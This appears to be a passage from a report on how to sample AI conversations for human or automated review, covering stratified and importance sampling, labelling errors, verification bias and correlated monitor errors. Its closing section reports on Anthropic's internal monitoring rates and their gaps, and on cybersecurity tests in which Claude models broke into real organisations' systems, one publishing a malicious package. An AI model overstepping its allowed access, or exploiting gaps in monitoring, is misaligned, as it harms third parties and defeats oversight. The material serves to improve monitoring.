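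An operator could also use an automatic judge's confidence to guess where outcomes vary. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. They divided each system's answers into ten strata by the judge's score and used 250 human labels per system. Compared with proportional allocation, allocating labels by the judge's confidence reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, and the change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

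In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in its highest-scoring stratum as almost certainly good, but people accepted only 77% of them. The formula cut that stratum from 25 labels to five, although its outcomes still varied widely. A triage classifier that is wrongly confident about the routine stratum could cause the same problem. When Liu and colleagues artificially made their judges more confident, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests on these and other data, and making the judges less confident reduced it in 20.

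Running a pilot did not reliably help. For all 19 systems, splits based only on pilot results did worse than splits based on the judge's scores. Averaging the two splits did better than the scores alone for 17 systems, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata. That is sensible for their data, where good and bad answers are both common and forming the strata often halved the squared error, but it would achieve almost nothing in the invented deployment.

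A compromise is to limit how far the split can move from proportional. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each stratum's standard deviation from how consistently a smaller model answers the same questions, and adds 0.75 to every estimate. Since the original estimates can't exceed 0.5, no stratum is sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. On tests with checkable answers, the method had up to 28% less squared error than random sampling and saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget. This limit gives up some of the possible gain, but it protects the operator from neglecting a stratum because of one bad estimate.

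### Sampling by risk score

Dividing traffic into two strata discards most of the information in the triage classifier's scores. A conversation just above the threshold gets the same chance of review as the highest-scoring one. An operator can instead set each conversation's chance of selection based on its score. To estimate the total number of failures, the operator then uses inverse-probability weighting, which counts each failure found as 1 divided by the conversation's chance of selection.

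A failure with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten when it appears in the sample and as zero when it doesn't, so over many samples it contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, which is correct. A failure with a 0.1% chance counts as 1,000 and also contributes 1 on average. The risk scores can therefore be badly wrong without biasing the estimate, as long as the operator knows the selection chances they produced. But a failure with no chance of selection always contributes zero, whatever its weight, so every conversation must have some chance of review.

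Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine this method, which they call importance sampling, with strata. Their stratified importance sampling first divides the labels between strata in proportion to their size, so that chance doesn't leave out a large group. Within each stratum, it favours cases that the model seems likely to have got wrong, and weights the results to correct for this.

They tested the method on six datasets: breast cancer diagnoses, two sets of handwritten digits, credit defaults, small photographs, and the proprietary Amazon dataset. The table gives efficiency relative to simple random sampling, so a method with an efficiency of 2 needs about half as many labels for the same precision.

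| Dataset | Model's error rate | Labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| MNIST digits | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits | 3.78% | 40 | Not given | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Digits | 3.78% | 80 | Not given | 3.44 | 2.20 |
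| CIFAR10 photographs | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The gains are largest where errors are rarest, which is encouraging for monitoring. On the proprietary data, 500 labels gave about the same precision as 3,200 randomly sampled ones. In the breast cancer data, the scores were so misleading that importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling, but the combination still outperformed it.

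The combined method did worse than plain importance sampling in three of the rows. The differences for CIFAR10 and the proprietary data are well within the margins of error, but the loss on the 80-label digits test is substantial. Proportional allocation can cause such losses because it sends labels to large strata where the scores suggest few errors. An adaptive version of importance sampling, which updates its selection probabilities as labels arrive, also did better on MNIST, with an efficiency of 10.3 at 100 labels and 12.8 at 1,400. These results come from selected configurations in a larger set of tests, which also varied how strongly the scores influenced selection. An operator who has to choose settings without knowing the answers may gain less.

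### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used inverse-probability weighting in daily production for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. For each item j viewed that day, the system computes a sampling weight

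wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

where Cⱼ is the number of views and sⱼ is a risk score from the company's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. Setting both to zero gives every item an equal chance, while Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. An item with 1,000 views and a score of 0.2 is therefore about 20 times as likely to be drawn as one with 100 views and a score of 0.1. The small positive number ε keeps every weight above zero. An item's chance of being chosen in any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

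New content may not have a risk score yet. Leaving it out would bias the estimate, particularly if people were posting a new kind of violation, so the system gives it the day's median score. A multimodal language model then labels the sampled items according to the written policy. The risk score affects only which items the model labels and how much each one counts toward the estimate.

Adding the risk score to sampling by views raised the share of violations in the sample 6.0-fold, 11.4-fold and 10.8-fold in three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, the company can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% between weekly averages. It keeps the violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't check how rare the violations are.

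Sampling more violations doesn't always make the estimate more precise, because a few items with very large inverse weights can dominate it. Pinterest monitors this problem with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision. If each sampled item counts with weight a, then

effective sample size = (Σ a)² / Σ a²

Ten items with a weight of 1 each have an effective sample size of 10. If one of them has a weight of 91 instead, the effective sample size falls to 100² / 8,290, or about 1.2, so the other nine items hardly affect the estimate.

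Dobi and colleagues simulated what happens when the risk score has too much influence. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, and raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, and the effective sample size was only about 1% of the number of labels. An operator that judged the four settings by how many violations they found would rate γ = 4 the best.

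In another simulation, Pinterest made the risk scores less accurate, as might happen when content changes and the safety model is out of date. The interval became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider with severe deterioration, while the average error stayed below 0.3%. Precision fell because the samples contained fewer violations, but the effective sample size barely changed. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of violations in each sample.

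An AI company could use the same design with few changes. A conversation usually has only one reader, so the company could replace the number of views with a measure of potential harm. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement, never to remove content or punish users. An AI company would find that restriction harder to justify if a sampled conversation showed that someone was in danger.

### Correcting for labelling errors

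The examples so far assume that reviewers never make mistakes. With rare failures, even a very low false alarm rate can badly distort the estimate. If a labeller recognises a share r of true failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless conversations, the measured failure rate is

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the invented deployment uses a labeller with 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 failures and 999 harmless conversations. The measured failure rate would be 0.19%, almost double the true rate of 0.1%.

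The error also differs between strata. In the edge stratum, missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the labeller would report about 590 failures instead of 600. In the routine stratum, it would report about 1,310 instead of 400. The operator might conclude that its triage classifier was missing most of the failures, even though most of the apparent failures in the routine stratum were labelling errors.

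An operator that knows r and f can solve the equation for the true rate, a method called the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here, (0.190% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) gives 0.1%, the correct rate. But small errors in f change the estimate a lot. If people rechecked 10,000 harmless conversations, they would expect about ten false alarms, but could easily find four or sixteen. The corrected estimate would be about 1,670 failures a day if they found four, and about 330 if they found sixteen. An operator has to check a very large number of harmless conversations before the correction becomes reliable.

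Partly for this reason, Pinterest normally reports uncorrected figures. It applies the correction if false alarms reach about a tenth of the measured rate, or if the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. People estimate r and f by checking a random part of the same daily sample. A separate set of convenient examples could give wrong values if the labeller makes more mistakes on popular or risky content. Pinterest also treats sudden increases as suspect until staff have relabelled the sample and experts have checked the items that contributed most.

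### Sending people where the judge is unreliable

People can also correct a language model's labels by reviewing some of the same items. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, use Neyman allocation to divide a fixed amount of human coding between strata when a model's scores assist the estimate. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, asks how many human reviews an evaluator needs in the first place. In Kim's design, a model rates all N items and people rate a share π of them. The estimate uses the model's ratings, corrected by the differences found where people also rated the item. To match the precision of n* human ratings alone, the evaluator needs

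1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − π)/π × (1 − R²)]

where R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings can predict. If R² is 0.7 and the target is 200 human ratings, an evaluator with 2,000 model ratings needs only 65 human ones. More model ratings help less and less, because the number of human reviews can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 in this case.

People should review more items from the stratum where the judge is less reliable. Kim gives an example with 500 items in each stratum and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3. The design with the fewest human reviews has 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. A design with 150 in the first and 45 in the second needs 195 reviews for the same precision.

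That comparison makes the saving look larger than it usually is, because few evaluators would send most of their reviewers to the stratum where the judge is reliable. Reviewing both strata at an equal rate would take about 101 reviews by the same formula, so the best split saves only about 7%. Kim reports savings over equal rates of up to 12.9% when the R² values are 0.8 and 0.1, and barely 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3. If the judge's reliability differs only moderately between strata, an evaluator may reasonably decide that the extra planning isn't worthwhile.

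Rare failures reduce the benefit further. When failures are rare, a judge's ratings are much more useful for choosing what people read than for adjusting the results afterwards. In the invented deployment, a monitor with 80% recall and a 2% false alarm rate would have an R² of only about 0.03, because nearly all its flags would be false. Using the flags just to correct the estimate would save about 3% of the human reviews at most. Splitting the conversations into flagged and unflagged strata and using Neyman allocation would instead reduce the variance by about two thirds compared with simple random sampling.

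### Failures that the sample doesn't contain

Inverse-probability weighting gives the right answer on average over many samples, but an operator has only one sample a day. If selection chances are proportional to risk scores, a violation with 1/800 of a typical violation's score is drawn 1/800 as often. It would count 800 times as much if it were drawn, but most samples don't include it.

Suppose a much better classifier replaces the one in the invented deployment. It gives 900 of the 1,000 daily failures a 40% chance of review. The other 100 are of an unfamiliar kind and each have a one in 2,000 chance. On about 95% of days, reviewers find none of these 100. They find about 360 of the others, so the operator estimates about 900 failures, with a narrow 95% interval of roughly 830 to 970 that doesn't contain the true number, 1,000. On about one day in 20, reviewers find one of the unfamiliar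 failures, which counts as 2,000, and the estimate jumps to about 2,900. The long-run average is correct, but the estimate is wrong nearly every day, and an engineer might dismiss the occasional jump as a glitch.

The interval is too narrow because the operator calculates it from the failures in the sample, which include none of the missing kind. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) identifies the same weakness in a related method. That method samples from a version of the model that fails more often, then reweights the failures to estimate the original model's failure rate. It can only reweight failures that the altered model produces, so it can miss kinds of failure that the altered model rarely produces.

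A tiny minimum chance of selection satisfies the mathematical condition but does little to solve the problem. Dobi and colleagues recommend setting ε below the lowest observed risk score. With γ at 1, an ε that small less than doubles the weight of any scored item, however wrong the score is. They give unscored items the median score, which offers much better protection but doesn't help when a safety model has confidently scored a violation as harmless.

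A higher minimum chance of review is more effective. Suppose the operator with the better classifier spent half its budget on conversations drawn at random from all traffic, giving each at least a one-in-200 chance of review. Reviewers would find about 15 of the unfamiliar failures in a month instead of one or two. The estimate's true standard error would fall from about 450 failures a day to about 150, but the operator would catch only about half as many of the familiar failures. Half the budget is a lot to divert, and the right share depends on how rare a failure the operator needs to find.

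## How a wrong risk category leaves failures unexamined

The operator in the last example gave even unfamiliar failures a small chance of review. Some failures have no chance at all, usually because every conversation of their kind goes somewhere that nobody looks. Four errors can leave a failure unexamined:

| Error | Example | What happens to the next failure of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier scores one request too low | It misses a question about "my painkillers" because the user doesn't name a drug | Another user names the drug, and the conversation enters the edge stratum |
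| The operator rates a whole category as low-risk | All cookery goes to the routine stratum, including home canning, where bad advice can cause botulism | It goes to the routine stratum |
| Nobody has defined the category | An agent frees a meeting room by cancelling a colleague's booking | It goes to the routine stratum unless something else about it looks risky |
| The system keeps no record | A partner's app calls the model without logging the conversations | Nobody can review it |

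An error in a single score does limited damage. Suppose the classifier catches 60% of failures of a given kind and its errors are independent. The chance that it misses ten in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Some of these failures will therefore reach the edge stratum, and reviewers who find them can look for others.

The other three errors are systematic, so they affect every failure in the group. A rule that sends cookery to the routine stratum, for example, sends every canning question there. If nobody reads that stratum, the operator is no more likely to discover the problem after 10,000 failures than after one. A blind spot is a kind of failure that the classifier systematically puts where reviewers read little or nothing.

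Operators can't cover every category just by writing longer lists. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, explain that a list of disease subtypes can't protect patients whose subtype was left out, and that new treatments or diseases can make the list obsolete at any time. *MATRI* (2026) reports that the weekly review procedure for a maternal health assistant changed as reviewers discovered new kinds of failure.

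Records can be incomplete. A channel may store its conversations but run no classifier over them. For example, The Next Web reports that Anthropic's contractor channel ran for eleven months with its biological-weapons classifiers off. A log may also contain an agent's final reply but not the steps that led to it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested the effect of omitting the steps by inserting 200 faults that left the final reply unchanged. A language model given only the replies still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It couldn't have detected the faults, because the replies were the same without them, and it flagged the fault-free versions just as often. An operator who looked only at recall could have missed this and concluded that the model was detecting faults. When given the steps, the same model flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 clean runs.

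### Why the classifier appears to miss nothing

Medical researchers have a similar problem with screening tests, known as verification bias. Doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose PSA blood test is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that researchers therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer. The biostatistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes analysed verification bias in 1983.

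In the invented deployment, an operator whose reviewers read only the edge stratum will never learn of a failure that the triage classifier missed. The classifier's apparent recall is therefore 600/600, or 100%, while its true recall is 600/1,000, or 60%. Even a classifier that chose its 50,000 conversations at random would have an apparent recall of 100%, although it would catch only about 50 of the 1,000 failures, a true recall of about 5%.

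The false alarm rate, by contrast, looks worse than it is. The classifier flagged every harmless conversation that reviewers have read, so its apparent false alarm rate is also 100%, when the true rate is about 5%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same two errors in medicine.

The edge stratum's failure rate of 1.2% remains correct. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that such figures stay unbiased if the test result alone decides which patients doctors check. In monitoring, the same condition holds if reviewers draw edge conversations at random. If they choose the ones that look most suspicious, the 1.2% becomes biased too.

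Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that estimates recall from the failure rates in both groups. In the notation of the stratified estimator, with e for the edge stratum and r for the routine one, it is

recall = Wₑpₑ / (Wₑpₑ + Wᵣpᵣ)

With the true failure rates, this gives 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.0004), or 60%. But the operator can estimate pᵣ only by reading routine conversations, and the correction is unreliable when reviewers find few failures there. Suppose the operator moves 500 of the 10,000 daily reviews to the routine stratum. On about four days in five, reviewers find no routine failures and the corrected recall is still 100%. If they find one, it represents 1,900 failures, and the estimate drops to about 24%. If the operator instead used Neyman allocation, with 7,820 routine reviews a day, a month of results would put estimated recall between roughly 55% and 65%.

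Researchers often overlook verification bias even in medicine, where it is well known. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had the bias without their authors recognising it. Another review found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

Online platforms have to check unflagged content for the same reason. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) argues that the only practical way to estimate what a moderation system misses is to sample the content it left visible. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) applied this principle to a mental health chatbot. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the automated systems had classified them.

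### A new failure that changes none of the edge figures

Suppose users of the invented deployment start 5,000 conversations a day about home canning. After an update, the model tells some of them to can green beans in boiling water, which isn't hot enough to kill botulism spores. This adds 500 failures a day, all in the routine stratum.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the edge stratum | 600 | 600 |
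| Failure rate in the edge stratum | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Failures found in 10,000 edge reviews | 120 | 120 |
| Apparent recall | 100% | 100% |
| Failures in the routine stratum | 400 | 900 |
| All failures | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| True recall | 60% | 40% |

Failures have risen by half, but an operator who reads only the edge stratum sees no change. If the same update had also reduced failures in that stratum to 450, the operator would report a 25% improvement even though total failures had risen from 1,000 to 1,350.

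Under Neyman allocation, reviewers would find about seven routine failures a day instead of three. One day's count could easily be due to chance, but after a week they would find about 52 instead of 23.

### Learning only from reviewed conversations

Operators use reviewers' verdicts, or labels, to retrain the triage classifier. If reviewers read only the edge stratum, the new classifier learns only from conversations that the old one selected. This problem is named after *The Selective Labels Problem*, which uses bail as an example. A court can find out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them.

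In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes a company that made small loans and had repayment records only for applications its loan officers had approved. It could therefore check whether a model was right to reject applicants the officers had approved, but not whether the model was right to accept applicants they had turned down.

An operator comparing two triage classifiers is in the same position. Suppose the old and new classifiers each select 50,000 conversations a day, with 40,000 in common. Reviewers have sampled the 10,000 that the new classifier would drop, so the operator can estimate how many failures it would lose. Nobody has read any of the 10,000 it would add, so as far as the labels show, these could contain anywhere from 0 to 10,000 failures. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial of two live systems can narrow such a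 range, because each system reveals some outcomes that the other hides.

Retraining therefore doesn't correct the error about canning. Logistic regression can't learn a weight for canning from data that contain no canning conversations, so the weight stays at its starting value, usually zero. Engineers who want more training data may count every unreviewed conversation as harmless. The data would then include 5,000 canning conversations a day labeled harmless, even though 500 of them are failures, and the classifier would learn that canning is unusually safe.

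Inverse-probability weighting doesn't help either, because there are no labelled canning conversations to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the usual corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even when the data record everything that influenced the selection. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label and that the recorded facts explain which cases get one.

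A classifier can also learn wrong risk estimates from the cases it selects. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulated an insurer choosing which claims to investigate. Each claim had two characteristics, scored from 0 to 1, that were equally strong signs of fraud. When the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted risk, it chose a claim that scored 1 on both characteristics every time. After 1,000 investigations, it knew how risky the combination was but not how much each characteristic contributed, and its estimates settled on wrong values. When the insurer chose claims at random, with chances proportional to their predicted risk, it learned the correct values. The simulation is much simpler than real fraud, and the paper conjectures the general conditions for correct learning but does not prove them.

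### When past findings direct future reviews

Operators can also create a blind spot by moving reviews to wherever reviewers found the most failures last time. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this process in police patrols as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day they draw a ball, return it, and send an officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

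The paper proves that if the officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the patrols eventually all go to the second area. If the chances are equal, the long-run division of patrols is random and depends on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, one area should have received about 57% of the patrols but eventually received all of them.

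The same thing happens quickly in the invented deployment. Suppose the operator starts with 5,000 reviews in each stratum, then divides each day's reviews in proportion to the failures found the day before. On average, the routine stratum gets about 340 reviews on the second day, 12 on the third, and practically none after that. The ratio of edge to routine reviews grows about 28-fold each day because the failure rates differ by that factor. If the canning failures began a week later, nobody would see them. An operator who keeps the sampling rates fixed avoids this loop, although retraining still repeats the classifier's existing errors.

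Reports from the public weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report crimes at the true rate. If reports and discoveries count equally, about 60% of patrols go to the busier Oakland area under their formula, close to the correct 57%.

User complaints could have the same effect for a chatbot, but only for failures that users notice and dislike. Someone who has just sealed a dozen jars of beans doesn't know anything is wrong, and someone who deliberately sought a prohibited answer won't report getting it. Dobi and colleagues designed Pinterest's measurements to cover what users saw, not only what they reported.

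Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction based on inverse-probability weighting. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In their simulations, this moved patrols close to the correct shares, though the results from PredPol, a commercial policing program, remained noisy. The correction requires officers to keep visiting both areas.

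### When the classifier and the monitor make the same mistakes

Reading some routine traffic helps only if the monitor recognises the failures in it. If an operator trained the triage classifier and the monitor on the same labelled examples, or built both from language models trained on much the same text, both may treat the advice about green beans as an ordinary recipe.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also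 found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that question difficulty explains little of this trend.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models make the same error. Applied to monitoring, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of failures that the triage classifier and the monitor would each miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

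share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The triage classifier in the invented deployment misses 40% of failures. We assume the monitor would miss 20% of failures if it read everything. The table uses the original 1,000 daily failures.

| Correlation | Failures that both miss | Monitor's recall in the edge stratum | Monitor's recall in the routine stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
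| 0 (independent) | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.28 | 135 | 89% | 66% |
| 0.61 (the highest possible here) | 200 | 100% | 50% |

The 0.28 correlation is an average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for probes judging whether statements were true, so it is only a rough guide for monitors reading conversations. At that correlation, an operator who tested the monitor on edge failures would measure a recall of 89% and might assume the same recall in the routine stratum, where the monitor would miss a third of the failures.

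In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models, pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, this share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

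By the formula, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in the invented deployment would reduce the failures that both the classifier and the monitor miss only from about 151 to 131 a day. Raising the monitor's recall from 80% to 90%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to about 93. The monitor's accuracy therefore matters more than its model family, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a more accurate monitor might also share more of the classifier's mistakes.

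When two models agree, the operator can't tell from this alone whether both are right or both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues can prove some shared errors without labels by giving both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept only the false one, the operator can't distinguish this from two correct answers without labels. The researchers also trained a detector for shared errors, which had an AUROC of 0.82 on statements like those in its training data but only about 0.65 on unfamiliar datasets, so it would probably be least useful for new kinds of failure.

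### Bad subgroups and changing use

After the update, the routine stratum has a failure rate of about 0.095%, less than a twelfth of the edge stratum's. But 10% of the canning conversations fail, which is eight times the edge stratum's rate. This is hard to see in the routine stratum's average because the other 945,000 conversations bring it down.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. They examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and found an AUROC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal. The overall figure was high because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test data already had drains. A model for hip fractures had the same problem to a lesser degree, detecting 98% of all fractures but only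 90% of the subtle ones.

According to *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), researchers have also found hidden stratification in ordinary image recognition. An operator can look for it by calculating failure rates separately for each topic and language. *SITO* (2026) does this for a commercial text-safety service, measuring recall by category of harm and comparing English with Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. But this only works if the log records the property that the failures have in common. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging don't always match the information most readily available to developers. A log that labels conversations about canning "cookery" would hide failures in those conversations in the same way.

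A low-risk category can also become dangerous. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) surveys methods for detecting such changes, called concept drift. In virtual drift, the mix of requests changes, as when canning becomes popular in September. In real drift, the same request leads to a different outcome, as when an update makes the model's canning advice worse. Many detection methods track a classifier's performance over time and raise an alarm when performance drops. If the labels used to measure performance come only from the edge stratum, an increase in failures in the routine stratum will not trigger the alarm.

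### Edge reviews still find more failures

The number of failures found is a poor warning of a blind spot, because reading the edge stratum catches more failures than reading the same number of conversations at random whenever the edge stratum's failure rate is above the average for all traffic. Even after the update, reviewers find 120 failures in 10,000 edge conversations and 15 in 10,000 random ones. Random reviews would find more only if the routine stratum contained over 11,400 failures a day.

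The drawback of reading only the edge stratum is that the missed failures are no longer a random selection. The table compares the two approaches over 30 days after the update:

| Kind of failure | Failures a day | Found by random reviews | Found by edge reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-stratum failures | 600 | 180 | 3,600 |
| Older routine-stratum failures | 400 | 120 | 0 |
| Canning failures | 500 | 150 | 0 |
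| Total | 1,500 | 450 | 3,600 |

Edge reviews find eight times as many failures in total as random reviews, but none of the canning failures. Random reviews find each kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs. If a failure happened once a day and stayed in the routine stratum, random reviews would find it about once every 100 days on average, and edge reviews would never find it.

Some evidence from fraud detection supports reviewing only the riskiest cases. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites a study of credit card transactions in which investigating those with the highest predicted risk gave high precision and also improved the classifier the most. But cardholders dispute charges they don't recognise, so banks eventually learn about many frauds that their investigators missed. Chatbot operators have no equally dependable way to learn about missed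 failures. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) also describes a strategy that occasionally checks random transactions, in case fraud changes in a way the classifier would miss.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces a similar choice when it selects tax returns to audit. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested selection methods on IRS audit data from 2006 to 2014. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered a lot of money but gave substantially biased estimates of underpayment across all taxpayers. Adding even a small number of random audits greatly reduced the bias, though it didn't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

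The IRS audits about 15,000 returns a year from a stratified random sample, separately from its targeted audits. It uses the random audits to estimate unpaid tax and find new kinds of underpayment. It also trains its main risk model on them rather than on the targeted audits, which avoids the selective labels problem. Critics object that random audits burden people who have paid what they owe. Random reviews of conversations similarly expose the messages of users who have done nothing suspicious.

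In the invented deployment, if the operator moved 500 of the 10,000 daily edge reviews to the routine stratum, reviewers would find six fewer edge failures a day. In return, they would find about 14 routine failures a month, about eight of them involving canning.

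## Documented cases of failures in lightly watched traffic

Companies seldom publish how closely they examine each kind of traffic, so when a failure goes unnoticed, outsiders usually can't tell whether a low sampling rate was the reason. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July, is an exception because it gives sampling rates for the company's internal traffic and describes several failures that went unnoticed for days or months. This traffic comes from employees, contractors and tests rather than customers, but Anthropic still had to decide which parts of it looked risky, as any operator does.

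### Anthropic's internal sampling rates

Two offline monitors examine this traffic. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only completions, meaning the monitored model's output, including its reasoning. The other, based on Opus 4.8, also reads the prompt, which for an agent usually includes the earlier steps of the task. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's description of the rates. In the table, a scaffold is the software that lets a model work as an agent, and extended thinking is reasoning the model writes before it answers.

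| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking from the most common agent scaffolds | Completion only | All |
| Other completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Potentially impactful tool calls from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
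| All traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The second monitor also processes everything the first one flags. ai.rud.is reports that about half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach the second monitor at some point. Another automated stage filters the flags and summarises the remaining ones, and researchers read about 50 agent runs a week.

That filter matters as much as the sampling rates. According to thezvi, it cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases Anthropic tested, it also discarded most of the true alarms. A failure can therefore be missed even on a surface where a monitor checks all traffic.

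Anthropic leaves some non-coding use out of offline monitoring, though it logs most of that use. Its monitors also skip any step in which the model calls no tool, on the assumption that such a step can't do damage. Thezvi objects that a model can plan or try to persuade someone in those steps, and that an operator should never create a zone where a model can misbehave in complete safety. He would give every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring pipeline in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

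The same low rate also produces far less review on a small surface than on a large one. In the invented deployment, 0.2% of the routine stratum would be 1,900 conversations a day, and reviewers would find a failure on slightly more than half of days. On a surface that carries only a series of 5,000 test runs, 0.2% would be ten runs.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records of cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

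All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. The affected organisations hadn't detected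 any of this.

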